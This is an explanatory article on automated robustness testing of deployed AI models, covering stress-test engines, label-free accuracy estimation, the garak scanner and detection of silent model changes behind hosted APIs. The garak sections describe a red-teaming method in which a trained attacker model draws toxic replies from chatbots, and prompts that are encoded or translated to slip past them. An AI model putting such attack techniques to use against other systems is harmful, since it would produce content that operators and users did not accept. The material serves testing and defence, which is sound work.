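# Automated robustness test suites for deployed AI models: how they test, score and report

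## What robustness test suites are and why they exist

An automated robustness test suite is a set of predefined tests that software runs on an AI model and its data to find conditions under which the model would work badly. The software, called an evaluation engine, selects the tests, runs them and records the results for the operator, the person or organisation that runs the model in real use and has to decide what to do about a bad result. Suites exist for models that classify or predict, such as those that score loan applications or sort images, and for the language models behind chatbots.

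Robust Intelligence, which sold a commercial testing engine, describes the usual arrangement in its product documentation. The engine runs dozens or hundreds of ready-made tests before a model goes into use. Each test covers one way the model can fail, such as mishandling missing input values or performing poorly for one group of customers.

### What an engine needs in order to test a model

Suppose a bank uses a model to score card payments. The model is a program that takes the details of one payment (amount, currency, type of shop, country, time of day) and returns a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability of fraud. The bank holds any payment that scores above 0.8. To build the model, the bank's engineers gave a learning program several million past payments, each with a label stating whether the bank later established that it was fraud or genuine. The learning program adjusted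 the model until its scores fitted the labels.

Before training, the engineers set aside some labelled payments. Held-out accuracy is the share of these that the trained model classifies correctly. If the bank held out 10,000 payments and the model classified 9,800 correctly, its held-out accuracy is 98%.

A suite uses two datasets. The reference set is data the operator considers normal, usually the training data. The evaluation set contains the held-out or recent payments used to test the model. Robust Intelligence required customers to provide both sets but made labels optional. Without labels, an engine can run fewer tests. For example, it cannot compute accuracy. This matters at a bank because the label arrives only when a customer disputes a payment, which may take weeks.

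The engine also needs access to the model. With black-box access, it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's inner workings. Robust Intelligence's customers provided this access through a short code file with a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Black-box access is enough for many tests. For example, the engine can take a genuine payment of 40 euros, delete the type of shop, send the payment again and check whether the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. A controlled change like this is called a perturbation.

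### Robustness to accidents and to opponents

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, takes its definition of robustness from an international standard: a robust system keeps working as well as before when circumstances vary. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) turns the idea into a subtraction. Let S be the system, δ(S) the same system after a perturbation of its data or of some other component, and E a measure of how correct the system is. Robustness is then a measurement of the difference

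E(S) − E(δ(S)).

If the payment model is right 98% of the time on the original payments and 91% of the time once the engine has deleted the type of shop, its accuracy has dropped by 7 percentage points. That figure applies only to that perturbation. The same model might lose no accuracy when city names are misspelled, so calling a model "robust" tells readers little without stating what it is robust to. NIST also asks that a system in an unexpected setting behave in ways that minimise harm to people, which the drop in accuracy does not measure. Holding a genuine payment and letting a fraudulent one through cause different harms, but plain accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

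Inputs can change accidentally or deliberately. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) lists accidental changes such as noise, measurement errors, data-processing errors and drift, where the data a model receives differs from the reference set. At the bank, a faulty terminal drops a field, or a partner company starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros. A fraudster who notices that large night-time payments fail will deliberately split a purchase into small daytime ones. The literature review *A.I. Robustness* (2022) calls the ability to withstand naturally occurring changes "natural robustness" and the ability to withstand attacks "adversarial robustness".

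A good result on adversarial robustness is weak evidence of robustness to accidental errors, and vice versa. A typical adversarial test starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Faulty terminals change inputs without regard to the model's weaknesses, so a model may handle nearly all accidental errors even if a small, well-chosen change to any payment would fool it. Conversely, a switch from euros to cents multiplies every amount by 100, a far larger change than adversarial tests try, so passing them doesn't show that the model can handle it. *Testing robustness of predictions* concludes that adversarial robustness need not be a valid measure of robustness to natural perturbations. The remedies also differ, because an engineer can repair a faulty terminal once, while a fraudster adapts to each fix.

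### How an accurate model fails in use

Held-out payments come from the same months, terminals and customers as the training payments. High accuracy on them shows that the model will do well if conditions stay the same. Goel, Rajani and colleagues give an example in *Robustness Gym* (2021). A model that finds names in news articles goes out of date as new names appear, so standard validation overestimates how well it does. Breck, Cai and colleagues also point out in *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper from Google, that validation data are always older than the data a live system receives.

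An average can also hide a severe local failure. Breck and colleagues describe a case in which global accuracy improves by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by 50%. If one small country supplies 2% of the bank's payments and accuracy there falls by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only one point, which a modest gain elsewhere would offset. One team the researchers interviewed ran a global service and realised during the interview that it had no check for poor predictions confined to one country.

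Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. Suppose the bank's training data take "payments made today" from a nightly archive, while the live system counts them from a stream that resets at midnight in another time zone. The live counts then mean something different from the counts the model was trained on. Measuring held-out accuracy cannot detect this, because the held-out payments come from the same archive as the training data. Engineers call the mismatch training/serving skew. Breck and colleagues found that it caused production problems across many Google teams and that few of the teams tested for it.

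Scores on a held-out test set tend to drift upwards. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *TextFlint* that repeated evaluation on the same held-out set gives overly optimistic estimates. Engineers who try fifty versions of a model keep the one that happens to suit those examples.

Goel and colleagues spent three hours testing a commercial system that judged whether a text was positive or negative, working with a member of the Salesforce team that had built it. The researchers had only black-box access. They checked 172 subsets of the team's data and found 12 on which performance fell significantly, by up to 18% on some topics. Performance also fell by 6% under simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a dataset from outside the company. These failures were in places where the team had not been looking, and the researchers found no decline on nine identity-related words that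 the team had worried about and already analysed. However, this is one system, tested by the makers of the testing tool, and a few of the 172 subsets would probably do poorly by chance.

Gui and colleagues ran a much larger study, with over 67,000 evaluations of 95 models on altered text. Almost all the models performed worse, and BERT, a widely used text model of the time, lost more than half its accuracy on some tasks. They infer that most of the models are almost unusable in real scenarios. The results don't fully support this, because the evaluations measure how a model handles a given alteration, not how often real users produce it.

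In *Stress Test Center*, a talk for data scientists, Maggio recommends using stress tests to choose among equally accurate models. These tests can check expectations that experts in a field already hold, for instance that a one-year difference in a customer's age should probably not change a prediction.

### Benchmarks, red teaming, monitoring and proof

Several other practices look for weaknesses in AI models, and the borders between them and test suites are not sharp.

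A benchmark ranks many models on shared data. RobustBench, for example, is a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack. A suite tests one model, preferably on its operator's own data, mainly to show the operator where it fails rather than whether a rival's model is better. The same software can do both. Goel and colleagues used Robustness Gym to rank services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that link names in a text to encyclopedia entries, and also to test where those services fail. They found that the services had trouble with rare names.

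Red teaming is an open-ended search for failures, by people or by programs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST terminology report (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes unforeseen behaviour among the things a red team looks for. A test suite finds only the kinds of failure that its designers thought to include. Most of the tests in TextFlint alter a text by a fixed rule, such as adding a typing error, without using the model being tested. Its 16 "attack recipes" instead use the model's prediction scores to search for a change that will fool it, so two models can be tested on different inputs. This search resembles red teaming, though its goal and method are set in advance.

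Production monitoring checks live data after release. Robust Intelligence's Continuous Testing product combined a test suite with monitoring by running the company's pre-release tests on new production data at regular intervals and raising an alert when one failed. Neither pre-release testing nor monitoring replaces the other. Breck and colleagues hold that no amount of offline testing can by itself guarantee good live performance, and they advise teams to send a new model a small fraction of traffic first. Monitoring is also limited, because the correct labels for live data may be slow to arrive.

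Formal verification proves that a system has a stated property. For a classifier h and an input x, the property might be that h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ within a distance δ of x. A proof covers every input within that distance, whereas a test engine that makes a thousand small changes to a payment and sees no change of verdict has checked only those thousand inputs. Certified robustness is a borderline case because it addresses the same question as a perturbation test, whether small changes alter the classification, but gives a guarantee for any input within a certain range. The guarantee doesn't apply outside that range, and few operators could express "customers from a country we have never served" as a distance.

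### From a Google rubric to today's tools

The ML Test Score was a checklist for people to fill in, with no software to run the tests. It contains 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals, so excellent model tests cannot make up for a lack of monitoring. Much of the rubric concerns engineering practice, such as whether a team can quickly return to an earlier version of a model. One item, which is close to a modern robustness test, requires sufficient quality on every important slice of the data, with limits such as an error rate below 5%. In a survey of several dozen teams at Google, no test was in place at more than 80% of them. Combessie (2021), in *How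 did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, names the rubric as one of the inspirations for Giskard, a commercial testing product.

In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, which lets developers build test sentences for text models from templates. Robustness Gym followed in 2021, from Stanford, Salesforce Research and the University of North Carolina. Its makers had noticed that each existing tool supported only some kinds of test, and they put four kinds into one toolkit. With film reviews as the data, the four look like this:

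- a subpopulation test measures performance on part of the data, such as reviews under 50 words;
- a transformation replaces words with synonyms and checks that the model still responds correctly;
- an attack adds a string such as "aaaabbbb" because it makes the model err;
- an evaluation set brings in other examples, such as new reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

Each test produces a "slice", a collection of examples. Users gather slices into a test bench, which they can version and share, and the toolkit records how each slice was made so that others can repeat the work. It also generates a standard report, which Goel and colleagues included because they had found that only 6% of 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2020 came with any information about evaluation. TextFlint, from Fudan University, also appeared in 2021, with 20 general transformations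 and 60 for specific tasks, in English and Chinese.

Commercial engines extended the approach beyond text. Robust Intelligence covered tables, text and images. The network-equipment maker Cisco announced in *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) that it would buy the company, and an update of 24 September 2024 reported the purchase complete, though a later company page gives October. Cisco now describes Robust Intelligence as the core of both Cisco AI Defense, a security product, and Foundation AI, a research team. It credits the company with automated red teaming and an "AI firewall", but does not say whether the older stress tests for predictive models are still on sale. The emphasis has moved towards security and language models, although Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications.

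Few open-source robustness tools stay active. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 GitHub projects and counted five as active, meaning that their main branch had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The largest of the five is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM contributed it in 2020 to the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data Foundation, which still hosts it. SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware and ASTRA-RL come from academic groups, and LLMart, a tool for language models, comes from industry. The inactive tools include Robustness Gym, last changed in 2021, and TextFlint, last changed in 2022. The estimated median time before a project became inactive was about three years and five months.

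The 28 projects deal almost entirely with deliberate attacks, and they do not include garak, an open-source scanner that sends a language model prepared sets of prompts and checks the responses. The count is therefore weak evidence of how well language-model scanners, or tools that test for accidental change, are maintained. An inactive tool can still work, but the libraries it depends on change, and a suite last updated in 2022 contains none of the attacks published since. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI system's documentation give the exact version and maintenance status of any robustness tool used to produce its test results.

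## How an evaluation engine runs a set of tests

### One run, step by step

Robust Intelligence calls its engine RIME, and its public documentation includes enough code to follow a run from start to finish. Its tutorial *Scheduled Stress Testing* uses a card-fraud model much like the bank's. The model classifies each payment from seven columns of data: category, card type, card company, amount, city, browser version and country.

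The user first uploads the model, the reference set, the evaluation set, and the model's predictions on both sets. The user then registers these files with the engine and states which column holds the labels. The engine returns an ID for the model and for each dataset, so later runs can reuse them without another upload.

The results apply only to the prediction function in the model file, which may differ from the system that customers use. If the bank's live system converts every amount to euros before scoring but the engineers leave that step out of the function, the engine tests a model that the bank doesn't run.

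The user then supplies a configuration file. Robust Intelligence's *Configuring Stress Tests* lists the required entries: a name for the run, the IDs of the two datasets and the ID of the model. Everything else has a default, including the choice of tests. Robust Intelligence's *Test Suite Configuration* lists nine categories of test, four of which run by default: attacks, transformations, model performance and subset performance. The other five cover drift, fairness, abnormal inputs, unclean data and signs of data poisoning. They run only if the user switches them on, so a default run can report no failures without having tested for any of these problems.

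The engine then repeats each test for every column it applies to. In RIME, for instance, the unseen-category test runs on every column that holds categories and looks for values that never occur in the reference set, such as a country the bank has never served. Robust Intelligence's *Fetching Test Run Results* calls each repeat a "test case" and all the repeats together a "test batch". This is one way a suite reaches hundreds of tests, so a count of failures can be misleading. If a partner company's data feed breaks, every column it supplies may fail several tests, and fifty failed cases may have a single cause.

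The user starts the job and waits for its status to read "succeeded", which means only that the tests ran to the end. If the status reads "failed", the user can inspect the run's logs, according to Robust Intelligence's *Querying Test Run Results*. A failed test, by contrast, is a finding about the model or its data.

### What the engine stores

According to Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests*, RIME records a status (pass, warning, fail or skip) and a severity (high, medium, low or none) for each test case, along with the test's parameters and the columns it covered. A skipped test produces no evidence, so it should not count as a pass.

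Some tests also store the row numbers of the failures. In one example, the unseen-category test fails with low severity on a column of operating systems because nine rows contain seven values absent from the reference set, including "Mac OS X 10_11_4" and "Mac OS X 10.9". An engineer who looks up those rows will see that some version names use underscores and others use dots.

A test's parameters can change its verdict. The same page lists accuracy as 96.9% overall, 94.6% on desktops and 92.9% on mobile devices. The test passes because its parameters allow a subset to fall up to 10 percentage points below the overall figure. An older edition of Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* lists the same accuracies but sets the limit at 0.1 points, so the test fails with medium severity. Comparing two runs therefore requires the engine version and parameters of both.

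Neither verdict reflects how many cases the model fails to detect. The 7,549 rows with no device type have the highest accuracy of the three groups, 97.9%, but the stored figures imply that the model detected three of the 163 cases of the class it is supposed to detect. Accuracy is high because 98% of the group belongs to the other class, which the model predicts almost every time. On mobile devices, the group with the lowest accuracy, the same arithmetic gives 45 detected cases out of 107.

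### Running without labels, predictions or the model

RIME can run with the two datasets alone if the user registers a dummy model to fill the required entry. Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview* and *Validating Your Model with AI Stress Testing* describe what each further input adds.

| What the user supplies | What the engine can test | What it cannot measure directly |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets, labels and model | Performance, data quality, drift, and the model's response to altered inputs | How the model handles conditions that neither the data nor the tests contain |
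| Datasets, labels and logged predictions | Most of the same tests | The effect of a weakness on the model, which the engine approximates |
| Datasets and predictions, without labels | Data quality, drift in the data and drift in the predictions | Accuracy |
| Datasets only | Data quality and drift in the data | Any effect on the model |

An engine with access to the model can test it on inputs that have never occurred and so don't appear in any log of predictions. In an example from the older edition of *AI Stress Tests*, RIME tried to judge how much the unseen operating systems mattered. It first tried to compare accuracy on the nine failing rows with accuracy elsewhere, but its parameters required at least ten rows. It then inserted unseen values into a sample of other rows and ran the model again. Accuracy stayed at 97.0%, an estimate that a user with only a prediction log could not have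 obtained.

A longer log would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the bank's log shows lower accuracy on payments with no shop type recorded. The missing value may make the model less accurate, but these payments may also come mostly from market stalls with old terminals, where fraud is harder to recognise anyway. To find out, the bank could delete the shop type from ordinary payments and score them again, which requires running the model.

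### Estimating accuracy without labels

RIME offers average thresholded confidence (ATC) for estimating accuracy in the weeks before the bank's labels arrive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022).

ATC relies on the model's confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. If the model gives a payment a 0.1 probability of fraud, it classifies the payment as genuine with a confidence of 0.9. Write s(x) for the confidence on input x. The engine takes labelled data and finds the threshold t for which

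share of labelled cases with s(x) < t = error rate on the labelled cases.

It then applies the same t to the new, unlabelled data:

estimated error rate = share of new cases with s(x) < t.

The estimated accuracy is one minus this share.

Suppose the model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 labelled payments, an error rate of 2%. The engine sorts these payments by confidence and finds that the lowest 200 lie below 0.71, so t = 0.71. The next week, 50,000 payments arrive without labels, and 2,500 of them have a confidence below 0.71. The estimated error rate is therefore 5% and the estimated accuracy 95%. ATC's estimate is correct if the number of low-confidence payments matches the number of errors, even if they are not the same payments.

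Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers and checked its estimates against hidden labels. On most datasets, the average error was 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar varieties of a known class, such as breeds of dog that were not in the training data. On one such collection of images, the average error was about 20 points. ATC is therefore least accurate when new kinds of customer arrive, which may be when an operator most wants an estimate. The experiments also didn't include tables like the bank's, so they only indirectly support using ATC there.

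Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model or about what has changed, no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data correctly in every case, so better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. For example, if large night-time payments become twice as common, more honest customers may be shopping at night, in which case a given payment of this kind is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Or there may be more fraudsters, who behave as fraudsters always have. Both explanations can fit the same unlabelled data, but they imply different accuracies for the model.

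ATC can also be too optimistic. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary payments, the model will be wrong with high confidence, few payments will fall below t, and the estimate will stay high. Garg and colleagues found that ATC can overestimate accuracy even without an opponent. In their simplified example with two features, this happened when the more informative feature no longer reached its highest values, which left more cases close to the boundary between the classes.

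RIME's version carries a further risk because it sets the threshold on the reference set, typically the training data, whereas Garg and colleagues set it on labelled data that the model had not seen in training. Models usually make fewer errors on their training data than on new data. If a model made no errors on its training data, t would lie below every confidence in the reference set, and the engine would count a new payment as an error only if the model was less confident on it than on every training payment. An operator can avoid this by registering held-out labelled data as the reference set.

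Researchers still use ATC as a baseline, for example in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). Assumptions also remain a difficulty, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

### How garak tests a language model

A chatbot has no columns to delete and often no single correct answer, so a scanner for language models needs a different design. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe one with four main components and a "harness" that connects them. One of garak's probes looks for invented software packages. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. A test for this failure works as follows:

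1. The harness selects the probe and the detector that belongs with it.
2. The probe supplies prompts, such as requests for a program that does a certain job.
3. A buff, if the user has switched one on, varies the prompts. It may put them in lower case, paraphrase them, encode them, or translate them into another language and back.
4. The generator passes each prompt to the system under test and returns the response. A generator can connect to a downloaded model, a web service or any Python function that returns text.
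5. The detector looks up the recommended packages in PyPI, the public index of Python software, and counts a response as a failure if a package is missing.

Other detectors search for telltale phrases or use a trained classifier, and can misjudge a response. garak logs every prompt, response and detector result, copies the failures to a separate "hitlog", and produces a summary as a web page. It needs no reference set or labels, because it uses detectors to identify failures, where the bank uses labels.

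The detector cannot determine whether a failure matters to a particular operator. Derczynski and colleagues argue that an output counts as a failure only relative to a policy on what the model may do. A company that runs a tool for crime writers may accept violent text that a school would not. Derczynski and colleagues also warn that garak cannot fully assess a model's security, since nobody can list every vulnerability, and that its probes were only in English.

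### Fixed and generated prompts

Most of garak's probes use a fixed list of prompts, so engineers can test two versions of a model on the same prompts and repeat a failed prompt after a repair. But a published list becomes less useful as developers learn to handle it. Derczynski and colleagues describe how scores on such a list keep rising, perhaps because the prompts have entered the models' training data, while fewer of the prompts resemble current attacks.

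garak can also write prompts during the run. Its attack-generation probe uses a second language model, which holds a conversation with the target and chooses each message in response to the last reply. For the published experiment, Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on conversations in which chatbots had misbehaved. It drew toxic replies from all seven target models, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B.

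These rates are a poor basis for ranking the models. Each target had at most 20 conversations of five exchanges, so the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 2.9%, could easily be chance. Each target also received different prompts because the attacker adapts to the replies. The researchers could not get full results for models from Cohere, whose service rejected the attacker's messages as too toxic.

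The attacker can also go out of date, because its training conversations are public and developers have used them to make chatbots safer. garak therefore saves successful prompts from its own runs so that users can retrain the attacker on them. Fixed prompts are better for checking whether a repair worked, while generated prompts are more likely to find failures that nobody has listed.

### Scheduled tests, release checks and alerts

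Test results from before a release can go out of date within weeks. RIME lets a user schedule a test configuration to run hourly, daily, weekly or monthly. The configuration specifies a particular evaluation set, so someone has to supply recent data. Otherwise, scheduled runs that use January's payments will not detect a change in March's payments.

Test results can also decide whether a new model is deployed. Robust Intelligence's *Querying RIME Results* includes a short script that fetches the results and checks one test, which measures how well the model separates the two classes within each subset of the data. The script deploys the model if fewer than half of the test cases have high severity, and otherwise reports a failure. This rule would release a model with severe failures in 49% of those cases, whatever the other tests found. RIME supplies only the results and the user writes the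 rule, so the bank might prefer to stop a release after any severe failure in a country it serves. The documentation also warns that the names and statistics in the results may change between versions, and users can pin a script to one version to keep it working.

For tests run after a model's release, Robust Intelligence's *Scheduled Testing Feedback and Observability* describes a panel that rates each run "alert", "warning" or "pass", separately for operational, security and fairness risk. Users can add monitors that send an alert when a test fails. A daily email, sent at 8 a.m., summarises the day's runs. The company's *Alerts and Notifications* explains that the engine sends no email for a day without runs, so an operator who assumes that no email means no problems will overlook a schedule that has stopped.

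### Whether simultaneous failures show a cause

Robust Intelligence claimed that its Continuous Testing product could also explain a fall in performance. The product linked the fall to tests that were failing at the same time and presented them as the root cause. In the company's example, a failed drift test creates an event "indicating that the model's performance has declined". But drift alone doesn't show that performance has declined. If more customers start paying in the evening, the data have changed, but the model may be as accurate as before.

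Suppose the accuracy of the bank's model falls on 1 December, and three tests fail the same day because payment amounts are unusually high, a new browser version has appeared, and many payments lack a shop type. Christmas shopping could explain the amounts and a software update the browser version, and neither change necessarily harmed the model. The missing shop types might have caused the fall, but so might a new kind of fraud that no test covers. Causes can also combine, for example if customers change their habits while a data feed is faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses this situation. Timing alone isn't enough to identify the cause, and with hundreds of test cases, a few may fail on any day by chance.

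The bank can get better evidence by experiment if it can recover the missing shop types from another source. It can restore them, score the same payments again and compare the results once labels arrive. If accuracy returns to its earlier level, the missing values caused the fall, but if it barely changes, the engineers should look for another cause. The list of simultaneous failures is still useful for choosing which columns to restore first. Robust Intelligence left the root-cause claim out of a later version of its introduction, where it promises only automatic alerts.

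### Hosted models that change under the same name

The bank holds its own copy of the fraud model and knows when the model changes. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model usually sends prompts to an endpoint, which is an address on the provider's server, and cannot see which model produces the responses. Providers often give an endpoint a version number, which suggests that the model behind it stays the same.

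*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why the model behind an API may change. A provider may install new hardware, change the model to block a newly discovered attack, or switch to a lighter model at busy times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers also save money by serving smaller models or "quantized" ones, which store a model's numbers less precisely. The standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation can change too. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on X ran with altered instructions three times. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

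Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months to see how often they changed. Each check sent a short prompt and requested a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The endpoints also returned log probabilities, which indicate how likely the model considered each of several possible tokens. These values fluctuate even when the endpoint hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests from two periods. They tested whether a difference was larger than chance would produce by pooling the requests, splitting them at random many times and counting how often a random split gave a difference at least as large.

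They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The provider Fireworks had nine changes across 14 endpoints, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a test result would on average describe an outdated version of the endpoint within six months. The method does not distinguish a retrained model from new hardware that leaves the answers practically the same. A detected change therefore doesn't prove that old test results are wrong, but the operator can no longer rely on them without rerunning the suite.

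A cheap check for changes in a model can show when to run the tests again. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $146 with a method that compares longer responses, and $332 with one that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions. In their laboratory tests, the log-probability method was also the best at telling models from slightly altered copies. These prices cover only the check. A garak run can send thousands of prompts, and a paid service charges for all of them.

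Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the tokens in the reply. It searches for prompts on which the model is close to switching between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model visibly alters how often each appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only replies.

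A dishonest provider could defeat some of these checks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs* warns that a provider might recognise specially constructed prompts and send them to the original model while ordinary customers get a cheaper one. A test that sends the same short prompt every hour would be easy to recognise.

*You've Changed* (2025) presents another method for detecting changes in a hosted model. It acknowledges that its results do not explain why an application has started to misbehave, but argues that developers who know the model has changed can investigate that change first. An operator can store the readings from a change check with the results of each test run, then repeat the check later for evidence of whether the endpoint still behaves like the one the suite tested.

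## What it means for a test to isolate one weakness

A test isolates a weakness if it compares a model's behaviour with and without one change and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the engine deletes the shop type from 10,000 payments and scores them again, and the bank's model makes more errors. The deletion must have caused the extra errors, because the payments, labels and model are the same in both runs. Missing shop types are then an axis of vulnerability, one way this model can fail, and the engineers know what to repair.

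### The average change in loss

Let f be the model, X an input and Y the correct answer for it. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest version, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. T is the change under test, so T(X) is the altered input, for example a payment without its shop type. The average change in loss is

Δ(T) = E[ℓ(f(T(X)), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

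where E[…] means the average over inputs of the kind the model handles. The formula follows from definitions given by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a study by a large team, most of them at Google. An engine estimates Δ(T) by running the model on both versions of each input in the evaluation set.

With the simple loss, Δ(T) is the drop in accuracy, such as the payment model's fall from 98% to 91%. The bank could instead choose a loss that counts a missed fraud more heavily than a wrongly held payment.

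The average does not show which predictions changed. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 payments before the deletion and on 30 afterwards. Δ(T) is 0.01 whether the first 20 are still wrong and 10 more have become wrong, or all 20 have become right and 30 others have become wrong. In the second case, the model depends far more on the shop type. Comparing the predictions for each payment before and after the deletion distinguishes the two cases.

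Using the same payments in both tests also makes small effects easier to tell from chance. In two separate samples of 1,000 payments, a difference between 20 and 30 errors could easily be luck. If the payments are the same and ten predictions change, all from right to wrong, luck is a poor explanation, because ten coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 attempts.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of keeping the pairs depends on the purpose. Counts for each class of image were enough for certain bounds on a model's reliability, but the responses to individual images helped the researchers choose which images to use in costly physical tests.

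*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the definition to models that answer questions about images. It damages only the image and keeps the question and the answer format fixed. Its 133 settings consist of 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each, plus seven changes that are either on or off. For each setting, the benchmark records the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on damaged ones. It also runs the models with no image at all to estimate how many questions they can answer from the text alone.

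A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester needs an extra control, which is to repeat the unchanged prompt and see how much the answers vary anyway.

### Subsets, shifted data and matched pairs

D'Amour and colleagues describe three designs for stress tests, which differ in how much they hold constant.

In a stratified evaluation, the tester splits an ordinary test set by one feature, such as device type, and compares the model's performance on the parts. Each part contains different payments, so the parts may also differ in other ways.

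A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The tester can apply T to every input, as in the formula, or collect new data, such as photographs from another type of camera. New data rarely differ in only one respect. For example, the other camera may belong to another clinic with different patients.

A contrastive evaluation compares the model's outputs on matched versions of the same input. For example, D'Amour and colleagues took a model that rates how similar two sentences are. They gave it short sentences about someone walking that differed only in the word for the person. If s(woman, doctor) is the model's similarity score for the sentences about a woman and a doctor, the measure is

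s(woman, doctor) − s(man, doctor).

Only one word differs between the two halves, so a result far from zero means the model associates doctors with one gender. An average over many professions could hide this, because associating nurses with women would offset associating doctors with men.

Commercial suites also contain many tests that compare two datasets without matching the cases. Robust Intelligence's *Test Descriptions* includes one that raises a warning if precision, the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag, is much lower on the evaluation set than on the reference set. The warning is useful, but it does not isolate a weakness in the model, because precision can fall even when the model has not got worse. Suppose the bank's model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, its precision is about 45%. If fraud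 then halves, precision falls to about 29%, although the model recognises both kinds of payment as well as before.

### Equally accurate models with different weaknesses

Models that do equally well on held-out data can fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many such models. To show that this happens in practice, they trained 50 copies of the standard image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

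The researchers then used ImageNet-C, which contains the same test images with artificial damage. Under the strongest pixelation, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. Under the strongest change in brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged ones, and its accuracy under one kind of damage was a poor guide to its accuracy under another. The 95% confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero, though with 50 copies modest correlations remain possible.

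A language experiment gave similar results. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test set. They then ran stress tests on, among other things, spelling errors and antonyms. Scores on two variants of the spelling test had a correlation of 0.8, but the correlations between spelling and antonym scores were 0.2 or less. This supports testing each kind of weakness separately, because ranking the versions on spelling would not have shown how they ranked on antonyms.

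Among 100 versions of the sentence-similarity model that were about equally good at their task, some also associated professions with gender much more strongly than others. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera type than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar camera type supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the researchers calculated that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, they checked four skin types for unusual variation and found it in one (p = 0.03). Four checks would produce at least one such result by chance about one time in nine.

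D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to others with the same design. So if the bank retrains its model every month, it needs to run the suite every month, even if the code and held-out accuracy have not changed.

### CheckList's three expectations

A tester also has to decide what the model should do after a change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced CheckList, organise tests in a grid. The rows are abilities that a text model needs, such as handling negation or names. The columns are three kinds of expectation, shown here for a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative:

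- A minimum functionality test checks a basic ability on simple examples with known answers. The model should not classify "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about flights.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the model's verdict more positive.

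Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare two outputs of the same model. They would suit the bank, which waits weeks for its labels. It could check that misspelling the city does not change the fraud score, and that adding more payments in the past hour does not lower it.

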